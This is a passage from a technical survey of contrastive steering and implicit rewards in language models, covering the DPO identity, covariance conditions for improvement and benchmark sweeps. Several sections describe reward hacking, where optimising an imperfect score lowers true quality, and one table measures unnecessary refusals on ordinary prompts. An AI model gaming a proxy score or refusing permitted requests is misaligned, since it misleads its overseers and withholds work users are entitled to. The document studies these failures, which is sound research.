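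The Bayesian account partly fits the experimental evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions. They measured how likely the model was to answer new questions as the persona would. Predictions from a formula in which the log-odds of the persona rise with the number of examples had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. However, each example raised the log-odds less than the one before, whereas an ideal Bayesian in their setup would weigh all examples equally. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, while steering needs the right shift for each reply.

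In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of Bayesian updating called the martingale property. If a Bayesian predictor fills in missing data with its own guesses, its later predictions must on average equal its current one, because the guesses contain no new information. They found violations in synthetic tasks with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short runs of generated data, but predictions drifted over longer ones.

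In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each many times in a row. The model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*. They study models that learn from the predictions they make after seeing feedback. They assume that the predictions with and without feedback belong to one consistent joint distribution, which they call an interpretation that training does not guarantee. To check it, they gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, first without a hint and then with each of four hints naming a different option as correct.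 If the assumption holds, the unhinted probabilities must be a weighted average of the four hinted sets. Suitable weights existed for all 100 questions with Qwen3-8B and for 80 of 100 with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

This test is easy to pass, though, because a model that follows hints puts nearly all its probability on the option named in the hint, and almost any set of four probabilities is a weighted average of four such predictions. OLMo failed mostly on questions where it ignored a hint. Shen and colleagues say that the test covers only a necessary consequence of the assumption, at one position in the answer.

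Steering can tolerate considerable deviation from Bayes' rule. If the contrast were always half the true log-odds, the ranking would stay the same, and doubling the steering weight would restore the size of the effect. Uneven deviation is more harmful. For example, a model might respond strongly to the tone of preferred examples but only weakly to their greater accuracy, and the contrast would then mainly reward tone. These experiments used personas, synthetic data and multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how even the deviation is for human preferences.

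### What separates the two sources

Even a perfect Bayesian would judge only which source a reply came from. Any regular difference between the sources helps with that judgement, whether or not people care about the difference. If the preferred examples happen to be longer, the contrast gives longer replies a higher reward.

Shen and colleagues found this problem in coding tasks. They scored each token of a model's answer by how much more likely it became once the model had seen feedback, such as test results. Generic tokens, including "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently", scored about as high as the tokens that expressed the choice of algorithm. To correct this, they subtracted a fraction of the log-probability that the model gave the same tokens when it saw the same feedback with an unrelated question. Training with the corrected score raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's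 average on science and tool-use tests from 63.8 to 68.2, and Qwen3-8B's from 66.0 to 67.0. Subtracting too much also removed the useful signal.

With human preferences, it is harder to tell which features of a reply are irrelevant. An opening phrase doesn't affect whether a program works, but people may prefer a reply that opens politely. A correction that removes everything generic could therefore remove part of the preference.

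A reply can also be typical of the good source without being good. The contrast adds up over tokens, so if each token adds 0.02 on average in favour of the good source, a reply of 50 tokens has a contrast of 1 and a reply of 500 tokens has a contrast of 10. The longer reply gives stronger evidence that the good source wrote it, but it is not necessarily better.

The exact wording of a reply also affects its score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with implicit rewards, using the same data and six starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the ordinary reward models on paraphrased or translated replies, but as accurate or more so on mathematics and code. The paper attributes the weakness to a heavier reliance on particular tokens, so training that raises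 the implicit reward of one reply may not raise that of another with the same meaning. This result comes from trained models and does not carry over directly to prompted ones. But a prompted contrast is also a ratio of token probabilities, and two paraphrases can receive different scores because the examples favour one choice of words.

### Replies that both branches could write

A ratio is unreliable when both of its parts are tiny. An error of 0.0001 in a branch's probability hardly affects the estimate for a token whose true probability is 0.3, but it could double the estimate for a token whose true probability is 0.0001. The plausibility threshold removes such tokens during generation, but it applies only to the positive branch's probabilities, so a token can pass even if the negative branch's estimate for it is poor.

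Small errors also add up over a whole reply. If each of 400 tokens has an independent error of about 0.1 in its contrast, the total is typically off by about 2, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 88%. Errors add up faster when they all have the same sign, which can happen when a strange negative prompt makes every sensible reply unlikely. The contrast then measures how badly a reply fits that prompt.

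A model can rank replies accurately even when it gives them low probability. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model could not generate any correct routes. It had learned small but reliable differences between unlikely replies through training. A prompted model has not been trained on the preference, so there is less reason to trust its ratios for replies it would almost never write.

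### What takes the place of the optimised model

The second argument uses the identity behind DPO, which recovers the reward from π*, the optimum of the preference-training objective:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Because the last term depends only on the request, anyone with both π* and π_ref could rank replies to that request by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign them.

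ICDPO puts a model that has seen good demonstrations in the place of π*. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, describe the more general technique of contrastive scoring, which rates a reply by the ratio of its probabilities under a positive and a negative prompt. The substitutions are as follows:

| Part of the identity | In DPO | In ICDPO's basic score | In contrastive scoring |
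|---|---|---|---|
| π* | Model trained on preferences | Frozen model with good demonstrations | Frozen model with the positive prompt |
| π_ref | Model before that training | Frozen model without demonstrations | Frozen model with the negative prompt |
| β | Strength of the KL penalty | Left out | Left out |
| β · log Z(x) | Cancels between paired replies | Left out | Left out |

ICDPO's extended score, which uses rejected demonstrations on the negative side, is a case of contrastive scoring.

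Cai and colleagues distinguish this from asking a model to grade a reply, which requires the model to understand the instruction and express a judgement. The model's probabilities may respond to a prompt in subtler ways. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) uses the difference between two replies' contrasts to measure how much better one is, and then fine-tunes on that measure. It justifies this by explicitly assuming that a token that improves the reply is more likely under the positive prompt than under the negative one.

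The identity also yields the steering formula. Cai and colleagues take the implicit reward from one pair of models and ask what the optimum would be for a third model, the one that writes the reply. With the positive and negative branches as the pair and p₀ as the writer, the answer for a whole reply is

log p₀ + (1/β) · (log p₊ − log p₋) − log Z(x)

This is the base-plus-contrast form with w = 1/β, so a larger steering weight corresponds to a weaker KL penalty. DExperts, contrastive decoding and ROSE all fit this form, with different choices for the three models.

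If the negative branch is the base distribution, a weight above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect. Using such a weight assumes that the changes the prompt already makes are a good guide to which further changes to make.

### Why the substitution is an assumption

The identity holds for any two models that can produce the same replies. If we define r as log p₊ − log p₋, then p₊ is exactly the optimum for that reward, with p₋ as the reference model and β = 1. Cai and colleagues therefore say that one can "pretend" that either of two models came from optimising the other. A prompt that asks for pirate talk defines an implicit reward just as one that asks for helpfulness does. Some reward always explains the difference between the branches, but whether it matches what people want has to be tested.

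Song and colleagues justify the step in ICDPO by an analogy between in-context learning and fine-tuning. Attention is the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens. In a simplified version without the softmax, demonstrations have the same effect as adding a term to the weights. Even if the equivalence were exact for real attention, it would show only that demonstrations act like some change to the weights, not that this change maximises human preference under a KL penalty.

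Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, make the same substitution in a fine-tuning method and call it the "In-Context Assumption". For it to hold, the prompted model must earn nearly the highest possible reward and stay about as close to the original model as the true optimum would. They say they cannot verify either condition theoretically, so they tested both on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a task that requires choosing the right software tool. Adding demonstrations to the prompt raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. The prompted model's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

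These results are encouraging but come from a favourable case. Each demonstration was an expert's answer to the same question the model had to answer, whereas preference steering usually relies on examples from other requests. The case is also favourable because tool use has right answers. The prompted model diverged less than the fine-tuned one, but that does not show it is as close as the optimum would be. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) uses the same reward in decoding, without any training, so it relies on the same assumption.

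*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives one way the substitute can differ from the true optimum. Suppose the reference model writes one correct answer twice as often as another. A reward for correctness is the same for both, so the true optimum keeps the ratio at two to one. A score based on demonstrations is higher for whichever answer the demonstrations make more likely, so the ratio can grow. Steering toward human preferences could likewise narrow the range of replies, even among those that people like equally.

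The identity is better justified when π* has actually been trained on preferences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) contrasted two 3-billion-parameter models with their pre-DPO versions. The implicit rewards correlated strongly with explicit rewards from a separate reward model. As the contrast was weighted more heavily, the implicit reward of the generated replies kept rising, while the explicit reward rose at first and then levelled off. For prompted models, the closest evidence is Song and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4's rankings, in which ICDPO's scores did well but usually not as well as a reward model's. The difference is therefore a useful approximation of a reward in the cases tested.

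### Scoring whole replies and steering token by token

Both arguments concern whole replies, while most steering methods choose one token at a time. In Bayesian terms, each token's contrast is how much that token changes a reader's log-odds that the good source is writing. These changes add up to the reply's contrast, but the softmax rescales the probabilities at every position.

Take a reply of two tokens. The first is A or B, each with a base probability of 0.5 and a contrast of zero. After A come two equally likely continuations, A1 and A2, for which p₊/p₋ is 4 and 0.25. After B come two equally likely continuations, B1 and B2, both with a ratio of 1. With w = 1, the two ways of steering give:

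| Reply | Base probability | p₊/p₋ | Product | Tilting whole replies | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 64% | 47% |
| A, A2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4% | 3% |
| B, B1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 16% | 25% |
| B, B2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 16% | 25% |

Tilting whole replies means multiplying each reply's base probability by its ratio, then dividing by the total of these products, 1.5625. The best reply then has a probability of 1/1.5625, or 64%. Token-by-token steering leaves A and B at 50% each because neither has any contrast. After A, it gives A1 a probability of 2/2.125, or 94%, so the best reply has a probability of 0.5 × 94%, or 47%.

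The whole-reply calculation starts with A 68% of the time because the best reply starts with A. The token-by-token calculation cancels this advantage by dividing separately after each token, by 2.125 after A and by 1 after B. In general, the two methods agree only if the divisor is the same along every path. It is the same in ordinary prompting, where w = 1 and the negative branch is the base distribution, because the probabilities at each position already add up to one.

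Scoring finished replies avoids the rescaling, but only for sampled replies. In the example, drawing three replies from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest contrast returns the best reply 58% of the time. A decoder could also correct the first choice with a value function, which estimates how good the replies that follow each token are likely to be.

The gap should be small for preferences that show in almost every sentence, such as a friendly tone, because the contrast can influence the text wherever the tone appears. It should be larger when an early choice looks neutral but determines how good the reply can be, such as which method to use to solve a problem.

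## What quality gap the contrast needs

Steering by contrast assumes the positive side is better than the negative side, which can mean three things. The example gap is the difference in quality between the preferred and dispreferred material in the two prompts. The average gap is the difference in average quality between the replies the model writes in the positive branch and in the negative branch. The candidate gap exists when individual tokens or replies with a higher contrast are also better.

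A developer can judge the example gap by reading the prompts, and the average gap by sampling from each branch. But steering raises the probability of candidates with high contrast, so only the candidate gap can guarantee an improvement. A wide example gap may hardly affect the branches, as with O'Brien and Lewis's incorrect worked solutions. Even if the positive prompt improves replies on average, the replies with the highest contrast can be bad.

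### Two covariances

Let r be the quality of a reply as people would judge it, and let E₊[r] and E₋[r] be its averages over replies from the positive and negative branches. Multiplying and dividing by p₋ turns the first average into an average over the negative branch:

E₊[r] = Σ p₊ · r = Σ p₋ · (p₊/p₋) · r = E₋[r · p₊/p₋]

The ratio p₊/p₋ averages 1 over the negative branch, because the positive probabilities add up to one. The average gap is therefore

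E₊[r] − E₋[r] = E₋[r · p₊/p₋] − E₋[r] · E₋[p₊/p₋] = Cov₋(r, p₊/p₋)

A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when high values of one quantity tend to accompany high values of the other. (The formula assumes that the negative branch can produce every reply the positive one can.)

Steering starts from some distribution, often p₊ or p₀, and multiplies each reply's probability by (p₊/p₋)ʷ before rescaling. A slight increase in w raises the probability of replies whose contrast is above the current average and lowers that of the others. Expected quality then changes at the rate

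dE_w[r]/dw = Cov_w(r, log p₊ − log p₋)

where Cov_w is the covariance under the distribution that steering has reached so far. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same kind of condition for choosing among sampled replies with an imperfect score. True quality peaks where its covariance with the score falls to zero.

The two covariances can have opposite signs because one uses the ratio under p₋ and the other uses its logarithm under the current distribution. They are still related, because steering from p₋ with w = 1 gives exactly p₊, so the average gap is the total of the small changes along the way. Steering from p₊ continues in the same direction beyond p₊, and the average gap doesn't measure what happens there.

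### When a better positive side makes steering worse

Suppose a request has three possible one-token replies. A is excellent, B is decent and C is worthless:

| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | |
| Negative branch p₋ | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.776 |
| Positive branch p₊ | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.794 |
| Ratio p₊/p₋ | 1.67 | 0.62 | 4 | |
| Contrast | 0.51 | −0.48 | 1.39 | |
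| Steering from p₊ with w = 1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Ratio alone, rescaled | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The positive branch is better on average, by 0.018. It makes the excellent reply more likely and the decent one less likely, but it also makes the worthless reply, C, four times as likely. A prompt that asks for expert detail could have this effect if it encouraged both good answers and confident inventions. C has the highest contrast, though it is too rare in both branches to affect the averages much.

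Steering from the positive branch with w = 1 lowers the expected reward to about 0.72. Using the ratio alone, which is the subtraction form with γ = 1, lowers it to about 0.33. Under p₊, the covariance between reward and contrast is −0.016, so even a very small steering weight lowers the expected reward. Steering from the negative branch instead gives a peak expected reward of about 0.795, at w = 0.8. The positive prompt alone therefore achieves nearly all of the available gain.

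The usual plausibility threshold does not help because it keeps C. With α = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05, and C has a probability of 0.08 in the positive branch. A threshold of 0.2 would remove C and raise the steered result to 0.93, but removing C without contrast would give 0.86.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as optimisation against an imperfect score gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the example, quality rises and then falls when steering starts from p₋, and falls throughout when it starts from p₊. They state as a theorem that these are the only possible patterns for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. But if quality is high at middling scores, low at higher scores and high again at the very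 highest, stronger optimisation can make average quality rise, fall and rise again.

### How large the gap has to be

These formulas don't imply a minimum average quality gap, because a larger steering weight can make up for a small contrast. But the weight also amplifies everything else in the contrast, so the result depends on how much of the contrast reflects quality.

For weak steering, this can be made exact. The expected gain is about w · ρ · σ_r · σ_c, where ρ is the correlation between quality and contrast among the current replies, and σ_r and σ_c are their standard deviations. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is about w² · σ_c²/2. Combining the two gives

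gain ≈ ρ · σ_r · √(2 · KL)

The size of the contrast no longer appears in the formula. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation of the replies' ratings (σ_r) is 1 point, and the KL divergence is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.3 points. A correlation of 0.6 would double it. The gain also depends on σ_r, because steering cannot choose better replies if the frozen model's replies are all about equally good.

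*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a related lower bound in reinforcement learning. If a proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy, the bound limits how badly optimising the proxy can turn out, in standard deviations of the true reward. The correlation can break down when optimisation produces behaviour that is rare under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, a policy optimised for a proxy learned to stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. For the same reason, a correlation measured on ordinary replies is better evidence for moderate steering than for strong steering.

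### The condition that guarantees improvement

A stronger condition removes the dependence on the starting point. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about policies that choose one action after another. An action's advantage is the expected result of taking it now and then following the policy as usual, minus the policy's average result from the same situation. The theorem shows that multiplying every action's probability by a bounded, non-negative function of its advantage that never decreases as the advantage increases, and then rescaling, gives a new policy whose expected return is at least as high as the old one's.

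The proof begins with a single choice. Draw two actions independently from the old policy. If one has a higher advantage, its multiplier f is at least as high as the other's, so the differences in expected result Q and in multiplier never have opposite signs:

(Q₁ − Q₂) · (f₁ − f₂) ≥ 0

Averaging this product over all such draws gives E[Q · f] ≥ E[Q] · E[f], which is Chebyshev's sum inequality. Dividing both sides by E[f] shows that the average result under the new probabilities is at least as high as under the old ones. A standard result in reinforcement learning extends this to a sequence of choices. If a policy chooses at least as well as the old one in every situation, its total expected return is at least as high.

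For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The multiplier is (p₊/p₋)ʷ, so the theorem applies if a token with a higher advantage than another at the same position never has a lower contrast. The guarantee holds for every positive steering weight and covers token-by-token steering, even though such steering does not reproduce the distribution from tilting whole replies.

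A guarantee that covers every starting distribution also requires correct ordering. If a worse candidate has a higher contrast than a better one, a model that splits its probability between those two will do worse after steering. Even a large average gap cannot rule out such a pair, although the pair may not cause harm in practice, because the starting distribution may give those candidates little probability.

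Frans and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, not on language. One set of experiments contrasted a policy that knew its goal with one that did not, both trained to imitate recorded behaviour. With a fixed weight of 3, success at moving a cube using camera images rose from 13% to 37%, and success in a giant maze rose from 4% to 30%, but in another maze, success fell from 46% to 41%. Larger weights usually improved performance, but it sometimes declined past some point. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, which trained policies do not provide.

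The control tasks also have an advantage over preference steering because the recordings show which goals each action eventually led to. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between the two policies is proportional to the chance of reaching the goal, so it ranks actions correctly by construction. A prompt with preferred examples contains no such record of outcomes, so the ranking it produces has to be tested.

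### How well prompted contrasts rank replies

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* includes such a test. Its method, DLMA, gave Llama-2 models a positive prompt about ethical guidelines and a negative one that permitted any content. For each request, the model wrote one reply under each prompt. The test then checked how often the reply with the higher contrast was also the one that GPT-4 or human annotators preferred:

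| Agreement | Model's own replies, GPT-4 | Model's own replies, people | Existing dataset, GPT-4 | Existing dataset, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77.4% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.6% | 80.4% | 54.4% | 53.6% |

The contrast did well on pairs of the models' own replies but was close to chance on pairs from an existing safety dataset. When the same models compared the replies in words instead, they agreed with GPT-4 at most 57% of the time on either kind of pair.

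The high figures overstate the evidence for a candidate gap, because each pair had one reply from the positive branch and one from the negative branch. A contrast is a good indicator of which branch produced a reply, and it was higher for the positive branch's reply in most pairs. If it had been higher in every pair, the agreement would equal the percentage of pairs in which that reply was better. Much of the 77% could therefore reflect the average gap.

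A large difference in contrast between two replies is some evidence of a gap in quality, and much better evidence than a small difference. On the same safety requests, GPT-4 preferred the positive branch's reply in 35% of pairs when that reply's contrast was higher by up to 10, but in 80% when it was higher by more than 30. This pattern may partly reflect length, since long replies can accumulate larger contrasts.

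Comparing replies from the same branch is a cleaner test, since a contrast that only identifies the branch can't distinguish between them. Song and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4's rankings came closer to this test, because the three candidates for each request came from one prompted model. The contrast scores did fairly well there, so the candidate gap for prompted contrasts seems real but imperfect, and it may disappear on text unlike the model's own.

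Li and colleagues provide a simpler ranking test with two models of different sizes. They scored three kinds of Wikipedia text by average log-probability per token and by average contrast:

| | Repetitive text | Sampled text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the larger model | −0.79 | −2.93 | −3.20 |
| Contrast | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Log-probability ranks repetitive text first and human text last, and the contrast reverses this order. But the contrast separates human text from sampled text by only 0.03, and both from repetitive text by more than ten times as much. It detects repetition, the fault that the smaller model exaggerates, far better than it detects the remaining differences in quality.

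### Differences that are not about quality

Even when positive and negative examples differ widely, they may differ mostly in something other than quality. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the positive and negative prompts for activation steering often differ by accident in length, sentence structure, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. The resulting direction may capture any of these differences.

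The covariance shows when such a difference matters. Suppose the contrast equals a times quality plus b times length. Slightly stronger steering then changes expected quality at the rate

a · Var(r) + b · Cov(r, length)

where Var(r) is the variance of quality among the current replies. If longer replies are better, the accidental preference for length helps. If the replies are already long enough and the longest ones are padded, it does harm. The sign can change during steering, because steering itself makes the replies longer. Good results with a small weight may therefore come from a confounded contrast that fails with a larger one.

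Wang and colleagues try to remove accidental differences when they build the prompts. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", for example, they ask the model to guess a word from a list of clues. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but the positive list adds "teller" and "account", and the negative list adds "bonds" and "reserve". They discard pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens and pairs that give the answer away.

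They also train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to distinguish the two sides, and discard contrasts with an AUC below 0.70. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After all the filters, about 130 of 500 candidate pairs remain for each pair of words. Passing the AUC test shows only that the model represents the two sides differently. Two sides that differed only in length would pass easily, so length needs a separate filter.

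The same procedure can steer behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues compared it with an established method that builds its direction from multiple-choice answers. GPT-4o scored how strongly the replies expressed the target behaviour, from 0 to 2. The scores should be high where the behaviour is appropriate and low elsewhere:

| | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, ordinary prompts | Honesty, misleading claims | Honesty, ordinary prompts |
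|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice contrast | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Matched clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

On ordinary prompts, a high score means unnecessary refusal or disagreement, and the matched lists caused about half as much. This suggests that better-matched prompts produce a more specific effect, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching, because the two methods also used different material and the clue-list method averaged three contrasts. The result comes from activation steering, though the choice of prompts raises the same problem for methods that use token probabilities.

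Even when two prompts differ exactly as the developer intended, steering by that difference can make the answer worse. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage with a wrong date, where contrasting the model's predictions with and without the passage may favour that date. Steering then makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate. Huang recommends testing these methods on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer, because an average over correct passages hides the problem.

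### Negative sides that are too weak or too good

A developer might widen the gap by making the negative side as bad as possible. Li and colleagues tested this with models of different sizes instead of prompts. Within the GPT-2 family, the text improved as the size difference grew, and contrasting the largest model with the smallest worked best. Using the same model on both sides left no contrast and produced highly repetitive text. Putting the larger model on the negative side also made the text worse.

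The trend did not continue to even weaker models, and a very weak negative side was probably worse than none. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, as the negative side gave a MAUVE score of 0.73. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL scored 0.92 to 0.94 on three kinds of text with GPT-2 small as the negative side. Nucleus sampling, a common method that draws only from the most probable tokens and uses no contrast, scored 0.87 to 0.91.

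Li and colleagues explain that a trigram model makes too many other mistakes to reveal those of the larger model. Subtracting its predictions boosts any ability it lacks, including ordinary grammar, whether or not the reply needs more of it. In terms of the covariance, most of the variation in the contrast is then unrelated to the faults that distinguish one plausible reply from another. Huang raises the same concern about negative branches in general, since subtracting one may remove ordinary language competence along with the unwanted bias.

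The temperature of the negative side has a similar effect. A very high temperature makes its predictions nearly uniform, so the subtraction no longer penalises repetition. A lower temperature concentrates them on the smaller model's most probable tokens, which are often the repetitive ones. Li and colleagues found that temperatures between about 0.5 and 1 worked well.

A negative side can also be too good. For the negative side in summarisation, Li and colleagues used a small model trained to write summaries. The results scored lower than the larger model's ordinary output on ROUGE, which measures overlap with human summaries. Both models' most likely summaries were already good, so the subtraction penalised text that the summary needed.

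The negative side should therefore share the positive side's general competence and differ in the fault that the developer wants to remove. With a single frozen model, both branches have the same weights, so a collapse in competence is less likely, though a negative prompt that asks for gibberish could still cause one. Gao and Das got good results using the model's own unguided answers as bad examples, which fits this recommendation. The negative side also need not be bad in absolute terms. DLMA, for example, requires only that the positive reply be safer or more helpful than the negative one.

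### Whether models use the preference in the examples

Preference pairs in a prompt are useful only if the model responds to which reply people preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on personalised reward models, which score replies for a particular user. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict a simulated user's choice, given four of that user's earlier choices in the prompt.

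They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of the examples without changing the text of the replies. They kept only cases in which the swap implied the opposite answer to the new question. Of the predictions that had been correct before the swap, an average of 85.95% did not change.

The models made some use of the examples. On a dataset with two types of user, adding the examples raised Qwen's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Its accuracy on new questions was only 53%, which suggests that it had memorised incidental cues in the examples. Explicitly instructing the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

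This finding may not apply to larger models. The two models were small, had been trained to output scores rather than text, and were often close to chance on new questions. A model that has barely learned a user's taste would probably not change its prediction much when the labels change. Gao and Das's labelled pairs improved the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are far more capable.

Contrast avoids part of the problem because it puts the two kinds of example in separate prompts, so swapping the prompts exactly reverses the sign of every contrast. But the model can still respond mainly to the topics and wording of the examples. If both prompts use the same requests, much of that response cancels, leaving a small contrast that may or may not reflect quality. MCA selects requests with a wide range of rewards, which widens the gap between the examples but cannot ensure that the model picks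 up the intended difference.

### Measuring the gap before steering

A developer can estimate the candidate gap without steering any text:

1. Choose about 100 requests like those that users will send, leaving out any that appear in the prompts.
2. Sample about five replies to each request from the distribution that steering will start from, such as the positive branch.
3. Have people rate the replies without seeing their contrasts.
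4. Run the model on each finished reply under both prompts to get log p₊ − log p₋.
5. Compute the covariance between ratings and contrasts separately for each request, then average the results.

Keeping requests separate matters because an easy request may have high ratings and high contrasts for all its replies, even if its better replies don't have higher contrasts than its worse ones. Suppose four replies to one request have ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 3 and contrasts of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5. The covariance is 1.0, so a steering weight of 0.1 should raise the average rating by about 0.1 points.

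The same data give a rough prediction for larger weights. The expected rating after steering is the average of the ratings, each weighted by exp(w · contrast). In the example, w = 1 raises it from 5.5 to 6.3. Token-by-token steering may give a different result, because this calculation reweights whole replies. The prediction is also unreliable when the contrasts are far apart. With w = 1, a difference of 10 gives one reply about 22,000 times the weight of another, so the prediction depends almost entirely on a single rating. Rank correlation is safer in that case.

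With 100 requests and five replies each, the standard error of the average within-request correlation is roughly 0.05, so the sample can distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero. The developer can check whether the contrast mainly measures length by repeating the calculation among replies of similar length. The developer can also randomly shuffle the examples between the two prompts, which should make the correlation disappear on average. If it does not, something other than the preference is producing it.

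A blind comparison of samples from the two branches is a useful preliminary test of the prompts. It can reveal that a positive prompt does not improve the replies, but the ranking test is still necessary even if the result is good.

These ratings can also help set the steering weight. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which uses a sample of replies, each with an imperfect score and a trusted one, to find the strength at which further optimisation stops helping. It needs only the scores, not access to the model, and calibration is done once. They developed it for choosing among sampled replies, so it would need to be tested separately for a token-by-token method. In their experiments, when the imperfect score consistently conflicted with the trusted one, the best strength was zero.

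## How strongly to steer, what goes wrong and what it costs

The steering weight determines how easily the contrast can override the positive branch's preferred token. In the (1 + β) form, suppose token A leads token B by ℓ in log-probability in the positive branch, and B's contrast is higher than A's by d. B overtakes A once β exceeds ℓ/d. If d is 1, a lead of 0.5 disappears at β = 0.5, while a lead of 3, which makes A about twenty times as likely as B, lasts until β = 3. For a given d, raising the weight therefore reverses close choices first and confident ones later. Some of those confident choices are habits the developer wants to remove, but others keep the text grammatical or factually correct.

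### Measured sweeps

*Steer Model beyond Assistant*, from January 2026, reports sweeps on five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its weight is the β of the (1 + β) form, so a weight of 0 is ordinary prompting. In one test, OffTopicEval, a system prompt restricts the model to a single domain, such as medicine, and the model should refuse questions outside it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-domain questions the model accepts and the share of off-topic questions it refuses, so it is low if either is low. The refusal rate is averaged over plain off-topic questions and ones designed to trick the model into answering.

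The negative prompt in this sweep described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role:

| Overall score | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 38.0 | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.8 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 54.1 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 50.2 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 45.7 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 49.6 |

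Llama had the most room to improve because it refused only 18% of plain off-topic questions before steering. At a weight of 3, it refused 63% of them and still accepted 96% of in-domain questions. Qwen-2.5-7B's score stayed flat even though its behavior changed. At a weight of 1, it accepted 72% of in-domain questions, up from 53%, but refused only 55% of plain off-topic ones, down from 66%, so steering had made it more willing to answer anything. Trick questions remained a problem, with refusals falling in four of the five models between weights 0 and 3 and rising only from 1% to 5% in Llama.

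The choice of negative prompt mattered as much as the weight. With "You are a helpful assistant" as the negative prompt, Llama reached a score of 49.9 at a weight of 1, but the share of in-domain questions it accepted fell from 99% to 73%. At a weight of 2, that share fell to 44%. In-domain acceptance fell in all five models, and Qwen-2.5-7B's overall score dropped to 37.5 at a weight of 2.

IFEval, which checks instructions that a program can verify, such as length limits, shows an earlier peak. These runs used the default prompt as the negative side:

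| Strict accuracy on IFEval | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3% | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.9% |

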